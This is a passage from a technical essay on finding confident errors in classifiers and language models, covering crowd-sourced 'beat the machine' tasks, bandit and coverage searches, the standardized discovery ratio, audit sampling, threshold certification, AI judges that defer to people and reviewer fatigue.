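In tests with planted faults, researchers know in advance where the errors are, but a company looking for natural errors has to pay people to find them. Each answer a person checks joins the set of verified cases and can help decide what to check next.

### Paying people to beat the model

Advertisers don't want their ads to appear next to hate speech, so some companies use classifiers to identify pages that contain it. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes how hard it is to find the pages that a classifier misses. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier catches 95% of those pages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it passed as harmless. Reviewers find more errors if they check the pages the classifier is least sure about, but those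 errors aren't confident ones.

Their solution, first presented in 2011, was to pay people to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Workers received one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence, and other people judged whether the classifier was wrong.

The first designs failed. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Giving each kind of error its own task solved most of these problems.

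For comparison, student interns checked random pages drawn equally from every level of confidence:

| Classifier | Errors among pages the interns checked | Errors among pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. The errors that interns found were mostly cases where the classifier was unsure.

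Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers' errors were similar to each other. They trained a new model to tell the two kinds of error apart, and it did well on workers' errors that were not in its training data. It did badly on the interns' errors, so the two groups had found different weaknesses. This is early evidence that confident errors cluster, but a worker who discovers a trick that pays 50 cents has an incentive to repeat it. The workers' errors would then resemble each other even if the classifier's errors as a whole did not.

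Vandenhof and Law's *Contradict the Machine* gives workers more help by approximating the classifier's confident predictions with simple rules and asking them for examples that break those rules. For the classifier that learned to sort cats and dogs by color, a rule might be that white animals are cats, and a worker could respond with a picture of a white dog.

### Choosing which group to check next

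Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the search into an algorithm, so that people only have to judge the cases it selects. It doesn't need access to the classifier's training data or internal activations. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class for which mistakes are costly, and collect the cases that the classifier assigned to it with confidence above 0.65.
2. List simple descriptions that fit many of these cases, such as combinations of words or image regions.
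3. Select descriptions one at a time until they cover every case. Prefer those that cover many new cases, whose cases have similar features and confidence, and that are short. Each description defines a group.
4. Have a person check one random case from each group.
5. From then on, check a random case from the group with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 · log N / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of checks in group i and N is the total. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the reviewer's time.

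The second term raises the scores of groups that reviewers have rarely checked. This is a bandit method, named after slot machines, where a gambler must choose between a machine that has paid out and one that might pay more. Suppose reviewers have made 20 checks in all, including ten in one group that found three errors and two in another that found none. Leaving out the time penalty, the first group scores 0.3 + 0.77 = 1.07 and the second scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73. The algorithm checks the second group next, and would return to the first after four more checks of the second if those checks found no errors.

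Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the standard method in one way, by giving older answers less weight. Reviewers never check the same case twice, so each error they find in a group leaves one fewer to find. If a group had 20 unchecked cases when an answer came in and has 10 now, that answer counts half as much.

They tested the method on movie reviews, objective and subjective sentences, product reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. For product reviews, they trained the classifier on electronics and tested it on books. For the other three datasets, they removed certain kinds of examples from the training data. They checked 20% of the confident cases, using known labels in place of human reviewers.

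The errors were somewhat concentrated in certain groups. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread over the groups, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. In the photographs, the algorithm often checked white chihuahuas (until none were left) and brown dogs, because the training data contained neither. It checked white cats less often.

Two of the baselines ranked cases by distance from the training data, using either the average distance or the distance to the nearest example. Both earned less reward than the bandit method, even though the bandit method had no access to the training data. This is evidence against relying on distance alone when people can give feedback. It is weaker evidence about distance from verified cases, because the baselines measured distance from training data and never used the reviewers' answers. The distances were also computed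 from input features such as image regions, so the result may not hold for distances between a model's internal representations.

The set-up made the search easier in two other ways. Leaving some kinds of example out of the training data almost guarantees clustered errors, and few companies could check 20% of their confident outputs. A company with 10,000 confident answers a week would need to make 2,000 checks.

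### Finding different errors

A search that returns to productive groups can find the same mistake again and again. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five errors that an ideal bandit policy found in a version of the cat and dog photographs. Most were tabby cats near a cage. They argue that a tenth example of a known problem is worth less than the first example of a new one, and propose valuing a set of discovered errors S by

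U = Σₓ cₓ · max over errors q in S of sim(x, q).

The sum runs over all the confident cases, cₓ is the confidence in case x, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 as distance increases. A discovered error "covers" the cases near it, and only the nearest discovered error counts for each case.

A blind spot might contain ten cases, each with confidence 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the others. The first error found there adds 0.9 · (1 + 9 · 0.8) = 7.38 to U. A second error adds only 0.9 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. The algorithm multiplies each possible gain by an estimated probability of error, which starts at 1 minus the confidence and changes as reviewers check similar cases. If the next case in this blind spot has a 50% chance of being wrong, its expected gain is 0.09. A case in an unexplored group of the same kind, with only a 5% chance of being wrong, has an expected gain of 0.37,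 so reviewers check it first.

By this measure, the algorithm did 24–46% better than the bandit method on four datasets like those of Lakkaraju and colleagues. It achieved on average 61% of what a similar search could achieve if it knew where all the errors were. The comparison favors the new algorithm, because the bandit method was designed to find as many errors as possible, not to maximize coverage. Coverage is the better goal if the company wants to learn what kinds of mistake its model makes, but the number of errors found matters more if it wants to correct this week's answers before customers rely on them.

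### Finding more errors than expected

Maurer and Bennette (2018) object to both methods in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. If a classifier is well calibrated, 35% of its predictions with confidence 0.65 are wrong. A search that counts every error above 0.65 as a discovery can therefore look successful by checking cases near that threshold, where the classifier's confidence already implies that errors are common.

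Maurer and Bennette showed that the problem was real by rerunning the coverage search on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's datasets. Checking the least confident cases achieved higher coverage than the search on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette explained their result by noting that the measure gives credit for finding errors near confident cases, whether or not the errors themselves are confident.

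Their alternative is the standardized discovery ratio (SDR):

SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence),

where the sum runs over the checked cases and gives the number of errors expected if confidence is accurate. Here are two invented searches:

| | Confidence of each checked case | Errors expected in 50 checks | Errors found | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.70 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Search B | 0.95 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

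Search A found more errors than Search B, but no more than its cases' confidence predicted. Search B found four times as many errors as predicted. When the expected number is small, chance alone can produce more errors than expected. If reviewers checked 50 cases with an accurate confidence of 0.95, they would expect 2.5 errors. They would find five or more, at least twice the expected number, in about 10% of searches, and ten or more in only about one in 6,000.

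A high SDR can also mean that the model is overconfident everywhere, which random checks would reveal without a search. Huang and colleagues' results for post-trained language models imply that a random sample of answers with confidence of at least 0.95 would have an SDR of at least 2.1 for the best model and 5.1 for the worst. A company should therefore compare a search's SDR with the SDR of random checks at similar confidence. If accuracy at a given confidence falls with distance, which Xiong and colleagues call proximity bias, a search that favors distant cases should have a higher SDR than the random checks.

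Maurer and Bennette's own search borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It values a set of discovered errors S by

W = Σ over errors in S of log(1 / (1 − c)) − average distance from each case to the nearest error in S.

An error made with confidence 0.95 scores 3.0, while one made with confidence 0.65 scores 1.05. The second term rewards errors that are spread out. After each check, a logistic regression on the cases reviewed so far predicts which of the remaining cases the model got wrong.

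With 100 checks, this search did about as well as the others on the two datasets where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold. It usually did best on the other two, where the overconfidence occurred at higher confidence levels. On the cat and dog photographs, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit method.

### Images whose labels change too easily

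Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, use a different kind of distance. They alter an image slightly until the classifier changes its label, and measure the average change per pixel. Confident labels usually take more change to overturn, so they subtract the amount that is typical at that level of confidence:

adversarial distance = change needed − change expected at this confidence.

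Reviewers then check the images with the lowest values. Such an image has a label that is easier to overturn than its confidence suggests.

The researchers tested this on three image classifiers, which they first calibrated with temperature scaling. On images of cats and dogs, the SDR was about 4 after 20 checks and still above 2 after 50, while the other methods, including random checks, stayed near 1. On photographs of faces, where the classifier was badly overconfident, the other methods also had SDRs of nearly 2. The comparison with random checks is the most convincing evidence, because both methods selected images with similar confidence but adversarial distance found more errors. Checking the least confident images still found the most errors in total.

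Many of the errors it found in the cat and dog photographs were pictures of dogs with light fur, or on a light background, that the classifier had called cats. They resemble the white dogs in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, which may lie close to white cats in the classifier's representation. Bennette and colleagues suggest that such a picture still contains evidence for the right label, such as a dark nose, so a small change is enough to change the classifier's prediction. Their result supports Shin and Kim's untested proposal to combine distance from reference cases with distance from the boundary between classes.

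*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, a follow-up by Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), extended the method to other kinds of data. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the classifier and used it to work out how to change each input. Where the classifier was not overconfident, the SDR was close to 1, as it should be. On a set of speech sounds, the SDR was about 2. They used only numerical inputs because it is unclear how to make a small change to a categorical one. Applying the method to a language model would raise the same difficulty, since replacing a word can change the question.

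In the follow-up, the facility-location search often needed many checks to find its first error, because until then its regression had nothing to learn from. It then improved quickly and eventually also reached an SDR of 2 on the speech sounds. The researchers suggest starting with adversarial distance, whose ratio tended to fall or level off as checks continued, and then switching to a method that learns from the answers.

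The first error in a blind spot is harder to find than the ones after it. Suppose a company's confident answers are divided into 30 equal groups, and one group is a blind spot in which half the answers are wrong. Checking two answers from every group takes 60 checks and has a 75% chance of finding an error in the blind spot, only a little better than the 64% chance with 60 random checks. Once an error is found, ten more checks in that group would find about five more, while ten random checks would find an average of 0.17 from the blind spot. Distance from verified cases might help most before the first error is found, when there are no known errors to guide the search.

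### Do language-model errors cluster?

The methods that learn from reviewers' answers all depend on errors being similar to each other. In the early experiments, researchers had usually created the blind spots themselves. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about errors that researchers did not create.

They collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems and had a range of language models, told to write like students, produce another 224. Experts marked both sets. The researchers then used a separate embedding model to turn each passage containing an error into a vector:

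| Measure | Students' errors | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Passages containing errors | 278 | 328 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbors | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Silhouette score | 0.334 | 0.518 |
| Best number of groups | 6 | 27 |

The silhouette score measures how close each item is to its own group compared with the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more distinct groups. The models' errors therefore formed more groups, and tighter ones, than the students' errors did. This difference remained when Mao and colleagues used a different embedding model and when they left out solutions by Qwen models, which come from the same family as the first embedding model.

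This fits the assumption behind the search methods but doesn't establish it. With only 14 problems, a group may just contain several models' wording of the same mistake on the same problem. Mao and colleagues also compared errors only with other errors. Language models may word correct solutions just as uniformly, and a tight group of errors is of little use to a search if as many correct answers lie among them. They did not measure confidence, and their vectors did not come from the models that made the errors. With 27 groups, a bandit method would also need 27 checks just to sample each group once.

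### Searching language models for groups of errors

Recent work looks for patterns of failure more often than for single mistakes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure mode as a set of failures with a common cause, and aims to find many distinct modes, with enough examples of each, in a fixed number of attempts. This is close to Bansal and Weld's goal. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for coherent groups whose average error exceeds the whole population's by a set margin. Neither definition requires the model to be confident, so a group that meets either one may not be a blind spot in the sense used here.

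*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how finding one error can help find another. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is farther north than London, which suggests the model may associate cold places with the north. A search for similar errors might therefore include the question of whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South". A person would then confirm that the answer is wrong and follows the same pattern.

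Their experiment tests only the second judgment. They used online comments that people had already sorted into groups, such as comments about women or comments expressing disagreement. They trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the comments to predict membership in a group. At each step, a simulated annotator labeled the comment whose membership was least certain. For groups defined by identity, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy. For the groups "disagree" and "sad", one version of the method barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

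A different classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on "disagree" with 250 labels out of 12,504, but that figure is hard to interpret without the group's size. If only 15% of comments belonged to the group, always answering "no" would be 85% accurate. The groups also came from the dataset, not from Llama's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that some groups are easy to pick out in a model's representations once someone knows what to look for, and that groups whose comments lack a common vocabulary tend to be harder.

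Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, come closer to a full search. Their method, stochastic error ascent, looks for gaps in a model's knowledge of Wikipedia:

1. Choose 40 paragraphs from a range of subjects.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions for each paragraph, including rewordings, with an answer key.
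3. Ask the model being tested, and mark each paragraph on which it gets more than half the questions wrong.
4. Find the 50 paragraphs most similar to each marked one, and choose 40 at random from the results.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, dropping any marked paragraph whose neighbors turn out to be easy.

A separate embedding model measures similarity, so the method works even when the tested model's activations are unavailable. The method treats closeness to known errors as suspicious, while the basic hypothesis treats distance from correct answers as suspicious.

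Across eight models, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% on an equal number of questions from an earlier method, AutoBencher. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 42% and 26%. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as another method, but that figure is hard to interpret because it compares paragraphs with failed tasks. Two other findings are more relevant to clustering. Error rates rose as the search went on, and choosing paragraphs at random worked less well than following earlier errors.

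The method saves human effort by having people check answer keys instead of judging each of the tested models' answers. Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer key correct. The method works only for questions that a trusted document can answer, which excludes much of what a company's customers might ask.

Song and colleagues did not record the models' confidence. Errors may have clustered because some subjects are obscure, and a model might give low confidence to its answers on them. To find out, researchers could run the same search only on answers with confidence above 0.95 and compare the search's SDR with that of random questions at the same confidence. They could also start one version of the search from paragraphs far from any on which the model had answered questions correctly, and count how many questions each version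 needs to find its first confident error.

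## Deciding which outputs people should check

A company that has searched for blind spots still has to decide every week which new answers its reviewers will read. One rule is to rank answers by the harm an unread error can be expected to do:

priority = P(wrong | confidence, distance) × cost of the error.

Reviewers start with the highest-priority answer and work down the list until their time runs out. Suppose one answer has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $500, and another has a 30% chance of containing an error that would cost $5. Multiplying chance by cost gives priorities of $10 and $1.50, so reviewers should read the first answer before the second, even though the first is much more likely to be right. If reading an answer takes $4 of a reviewer's time, the second isn't worth checking.

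The company can estimate the probability from answers people have already checked, for example with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · log(c / (1 − c)) + b₂ · d,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, c is the confidence and d is the distance. Agreement among samples can be a third input. If distance adds nothing to confidence, b₂ should be close to zero. With few checked answers it may not be, and noise in the distances will then reorder the confident answers, as may have happened with Gogulapati's image classifier.

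A second signal is worth this risk because adjusting confidence alone achieves little. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a system's accuracy at each level of coverage, the share of questions it answers, with that of a perfect ranking. If a model is right on 80% of questions, a perfect ranking would let it answer 80% without an error, or 90% with about 89% accuracy (0.8/0.9). Real systems fall short partly because they rank some wrong answers above right ones. Rescaling confidence hardly narrows this gap, but a score that uses more information about the input can narrow it. Calibration still matters when some errors do more harm than others. If the company believes a confident answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and the true figure is 5%, it gives that answer a tenth of the priority it should have.

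### A budget of 200 checks

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers in a week, and the company can check 200 of them. These invented numbers show what is at stake:

| Group | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement, near verified cases | 7,000 | 200 | 2.9% |
| High agreement, far from verified cases | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Low agreement | 2,000 | 700 | 35% |

The expected results of three ways to spend the checks are:

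| Where the 200 checks go | High-agreement errors found | Low-agreement errors found | Errors left, out of 1,020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 0 | 70 | 950 |
| High agreement, at random | 8 | 0 | 1,012 |
| High agreement, far | 24 | 0 | 996 |

Checking the far answers finds three times as many high-agreement errors as checking at random, even though the near/far split has an AUROC of only 0.63 among high-agreement answers. If distance were unrelated to errors, the far group would contain 40 errors instead of 120, and 200 checks there would find 8, the same as 200 random checks.

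Checking low-agreement answers still finds the most errors, so the company should start there if all errors are equally harmful. The ranking rule favors the far group only if a high-agreement error does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a low-agreement one (35% divided by 12%). That is plausible if the company sends high-agreement answers straight to customers and withholds the others. But withholding all 2,000 low-agreement answers also deprives customers of 1,300 correct ones. If the company sends all 2,000 unchecked, it releases 700 errors in answers already flagged by low agreement, more than twice the number that distance could help find.

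The difference in error rates between the far and near groups is assumed, and no study seems to have measured it for answers on which a language model's samples agree. A company could roughly estimate it by checking 100 random answers from each high-agreement group. With the rates above, it would expect to find about 12 errors in the far group and 3 in the near one.

### Why some checks must stay random

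If reviewers check only the top-ranked answers, the company can't find out whether the ranking is right. A widespread misconception that lies close to verified cases would stay at the bottom every week, so reviewers would never check it and the regression would never get the data to correct its estimate. The error rate among checked answers would also be a poor estimate of the error rate among the unchecked ones.

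Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend giving every output a known chance of a human check that is never zero. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ eᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the checked answers, N is the number of answers in total, eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that answer i had of being checked. If the company divides its 200 checks among the three groups and chooses at random within each, it can expect:

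| Group | Checks | Chance of a check | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 100 | 5% | 35 | 20 | 700 |
| High agreement, far | 60 | 6% | 7.2 | 16.7 | 120 |
| High agreement, near | 40 | 0.57% | 1.1 | 175 | 200 |

About 22% of the checked answers are wrong, but the weighted estimate averages 1,020 errors, or 10.2%, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, roughly the same as for 200 checks chosen at random from all 10,000 answers. Those random checks would find about 20 errors, compared with 43 here. The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the near group, where one extra error raises it by 1.75 percentage points. Cutting that group to 10 checks would raise the standard error to almost 4 points.

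Ameur and colleagues reduce this noise by starting from a predicted probability of error for every answer, mᵢ, and using the human checks to correct the predictions:

estimated error rate = average over all answers of [mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) · (eᵢ − mᵢ)],

where Rᵢ is 1 if someone checked the answer and 0 if not. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because its validity depends only on the known chances, while good predictions make it more precise. On a partly simulated benchmark, Ameur and colleagues estimated the success rates of four AI agents from an AI judge's verdicts. When they corrected the verdicts with error rates measured once for all agents, the largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, and the agents never came out in the right order in 250 trials. With random human checks, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

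Dividing checks equally among groups can waste them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 human labels. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks and 2.46 when each got checks in proportion to its size. The stated confidence did not have to be calibrated, because it was used only to form the groups.

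If a manager recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every answer and stops when it looks good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 cases. The ordinary intervals contained the true value every time they were computed in only 53.5% of the streams. Wider intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but their guarantee holds only if the model and the mix of tasks stay the same.

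### Certifying a threshold

Instead of ranking answers, a company may want to promise that at most 5% of the answers it releases unread are wrong. To support this promise, reviewers check a random sample of the answers that pass a threshold. The Clopper-Pearson bound then gives the highest error rate compatible with the result. If they find k errors in m checks, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. With no errors, the bound U satisfies

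(1 − U)ᵐ = 0.05.

Setting U to 5% gives m = 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510. If the reviewers find one error, the company needs 93 checks in total to make the same promise, and if they find two, it needs 124.

Many systems that meet the target will still fail this test. In the example, 4% of high-agreement answers are wrong, so 59 checks would find no errors only 9% of the time. Even with a true error rate of 1%, this would happen only 55% of the time. A certificate also covers only the average error rate. The high-agreement answers as a whole meet a 5% limit, but their far group has an error rate of 12%. Distance could help define a separate group to certify, which would need at least 59 error-free checks of its own.

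*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes choosing the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping an upper bound on the error rate within the target. Trying many thresholds on the same checks makes it more likely that one passes by luck. With 20 thresholds, a simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a lucky pass by 20, which raises the number of error-free checks required from 59 to 117.

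*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. A false certificate can then occur only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes by luck. However, an early failure ends the search. At a 5% target, only one of the paper's six runs on ordinary data certified any threshold. In another run, the strictest threshold failed although later ones would have passed.

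### When the questions change

A certificate assumes that future answers come from the same distribution as the checked ones. In the example, if the share of high-agreement answers that come from far questions grows from one-eighth to one-half, the error rate rises from 4% to 7.4%, even though the model is no worse on either kind of question. The company could correct for this by reweighting the groups, but only if the error rate within each group stays the same. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, a guarantee that covers arbitrary changes must assume something about the data or allow the system to decline some cases.

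Confidence often gets worse at ranking errors when the inputs change, which is when the company needs it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital. The more the images changed, the further accuracy fell below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

Saeed and colleagues measured how often certified error limits failed when the data changed. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among fixed options. They certified confidence thresholds with a 10% error limit, then tested them on nine kinds of changed data with three training runs each. When the threshold used the probability of the top option, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests and the larger one in 5. When the score also included the number of options and the gap between the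 top two, these counts fell to 5 and 3. For some tasks, no threshold could keep errors within the limit. On banking requests and financial news, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30–60% of the time.

Saeed and colleagues added distance from ordinary labeled inputs to their full learned score, and it didn't help. Across limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the number of broken limits rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. They explain that the score was trained on two kinds of unfamiliar data in which the model was usually wrong on distant inputs, but this pattern held in only some of the test sets. The reference set wasn't restricted to cases the model had answered correctly, so this isn't a direct test of distance from verified cases. It does show that a company shouldn't assume b₂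 stays the same when its questions change.

Saeed and colleagues also tried using distance only to choose which of two thresholds to apply, and this made little difference. Applying the stricter threshold to every input broke the 10% limit in only 3 tests for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one, but it lowered the share of questions answered, from 60.1% to 52.7% for the larger model. They noticed this after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

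### Sending cases to people or to other models

A person should take over a question only when the person is likely to do better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on an obscure question and the available reviewer has a 55% chance, a review costs time and slightly lowers accuracy. Methods for "learning to defer" therefore compare the two chances, and hand over the case when

P(person right | input) − P(model right | input)

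is large enough to justify the cost. A misconception that reviewers share with the model is one case in which this difference may be zero or negative, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

#### Dividing preference labels

Developers face the same choice when they collect judgments about which of two answers is better. They use these preference labels to train a reward model, which then scores a language model's answers during further training. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, save human effort in four steps:

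1. Have a language model label every pair.
2. Train a reward model on those labels.
3. Rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels, and have people correct many of those it disagrees with.
4. Train again on the corrected labels and the ones most likely to be right, and repeat.

On two datasets, the method matched the quality of full human labeling using 6–7% of the human labels. It works best when the labeling model's errors conflict with its other labels. If the labeling model consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer, the reward model may learn that preference and give scores that agree with the wrong labels. Before the corrections begin, people check a small sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from the pairs with the strongest agreement. This check can reveal a large misalignment but could easily miss a small blind spot.

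Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, instead use a form of distance. Their reward model keeps two kinds of uncertainty apart: how close the two answers are in quality, and how far the pair lies from the training data. They measure the second as

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a transformed representation of the pair, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ gives more weight to directions that the training pairs rarely cover. If u is above a threshold, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the pair. On a benchmark designed to expose biases about style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the 44% of pairs with the highest u to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs and 88.1% for all pairs.

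This is encouraging evidence for routing by distance, and the reference set consisted of preference pairs rather than arbitrary text. But Xu, Lu and colleagues compared their method only with random routing. They suggest sending people the pairs about which the reward model is least confident, but have not tested this. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties for people to judge because those answers teach a reward model the most, but a search for confident errors would skip those pairs.

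#### AI judges that ask for help

An AI judge can read every answer and send only some to people for review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the system accepts the judge's verdict if the judge is confident. Otherwise, it retrieves evidence and runs the judge again, and a person reviews the case if the judge is still uncertain.

Such systems don't always reach their target rate of agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested chains of increasingly strong judges that were supposed to agree with people on at least 85% of the cases they decided. With the best method and one chain of three models, 94.8% of runs met the target on one dataset but only 51.6% on another. Relying on GPT-4's stated confidence alone met the target in none of the runs on two of the four datasets.

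When Jev passes only its uncertain verdicts to a second AI judge, its confident errors go unchecked. A second judge would catch few of the most confident ones anyway, because other AI judges repeat nearly all of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the faster, cheaper judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the test answers. People therefore need to check some of Jev's confident verdicts, chosen at random or by a signal other than confidence.

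Nor does a judge necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share a of wrong ones, and accepts a share q overall, the accuracy is

accuracy = (q − a) / (s − a).

People have to label answers to estimate s and a, and they have to label more when s and a are closer together. A judge that accepted every answer would be right 80% of the time about a model with 80% accuracy, but would detect no errors. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on the multiple-choice questions, and only 6 reduced the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, but using it required four times as many human labels as checking answers at random. On a benchmark that included images, no pairing reduced the number of human labels needed.

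### Adding new verified cases

Each week's checks add both correct answers and errors to the reference set. If reviewers find that the answers in a distant region are correct, the region is no longer distant, and reviewers check other regions in later weeks.

These distances shrink slowly when representations have many dimensions. If cases are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional space, doubling the reference set shortens the typical distance to the nearest case by only about 7%. The change still affects the ranking rule, because a distance that counted as "far" in January may be rare by June. The company should therefore refit the regression and set a new distance threshold after each large update.

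The company should also keep some randomly checked answers out of the reference set and use them for testing, because an answer in the set has a distance of zero from itself. The other checks focus on suspicious answers, so the set will contain a larger share of errors than normal traffic does. The company can correct its estimates for this if it has recorded each answer's chance of being checked.

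Old thresholds may not apply to new kinds of questions. Saeed and colleagues add labeled examples of each new kind to their reference data and certify a separate threshold with 160 further examples. They also monitor how often the model chooses each answer. This check detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of correct answers that monitoring confidence or representations missed. Updating can still make the method less reliable on older questions. After the smaller model had adapted to three new tasks, 11.6% of the answers accepted under a newly certified threshold for its original tasks were wrong, above the 10% limit. For the larger model, the rate was 4.7%.

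### Reviewers' mistakes and workload

The budget example assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose they catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct answers:

| 200 checks | Real errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, far | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| High agreement, at random | 6.4 | 9.6 |

Most of the answers that reviewers reject in the random checks are correct, and the audit would report an error rate of 8%, twice the true rate. Reviewers reject 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so a formula like the one for AI judges gives a corrected error rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Having a second person read the 16 rejected answers would remove nearly all the false rejections, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Any labels that are still wrong go into the reference set, so they affect more than this week's estimate.

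Reviewers may also defer to the system they are checking. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit of 1,000 records from a collection of 19,405 that an AI system had labeled. The reviewer could not see the system's labels or reasons. When reviewers have to judge the answer itself, a company must show it to them, but it can still hide the system's confidence, the answer's distance from verified cases and the reason it was chosen for checking.

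Long tasks make each check slower. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents. The error typically began 18% of the way through, and 72% of the runs contained evidence against it before they failed. A reviewer who reads only the final result would miss that evidence.

A reviewer's workload also affects which outputs are worth sending to them. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. They trained a system to decide which images to send to a person, taking into account how many the person had already seen. In one simulation of 200-image sessions, the person's accuracy peaked at 80–100% and then fell toward 40–50%, while the classifier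 was right 65% of the time. Sending a difficult image to a tired reviewer could therefore reduce accuracy. Their system was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of images the person handled. But the fatigue was simulated, and the simulated reviewers made random mistakes, whereas real reviewers may repeatedly miss the same convincing errors.

A company might respond by showing reviewers the highest-priority answers first, while the reviewers are fresh. If it does, it should spread the random checks throughout the day. If those checks all came last, tired reviewers would miss more of the errors in them, and the company would underestimate how often its model is wrong.

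## When agreement serves as the training reward

When reviewers miss a consistent error, a customer may receive a wrong answer. Some developers now train models without labels by rewarding the answers that a model's samples agree on. If the model makes a consistent error during this training, the reward can make it even more likely to repeat the error.

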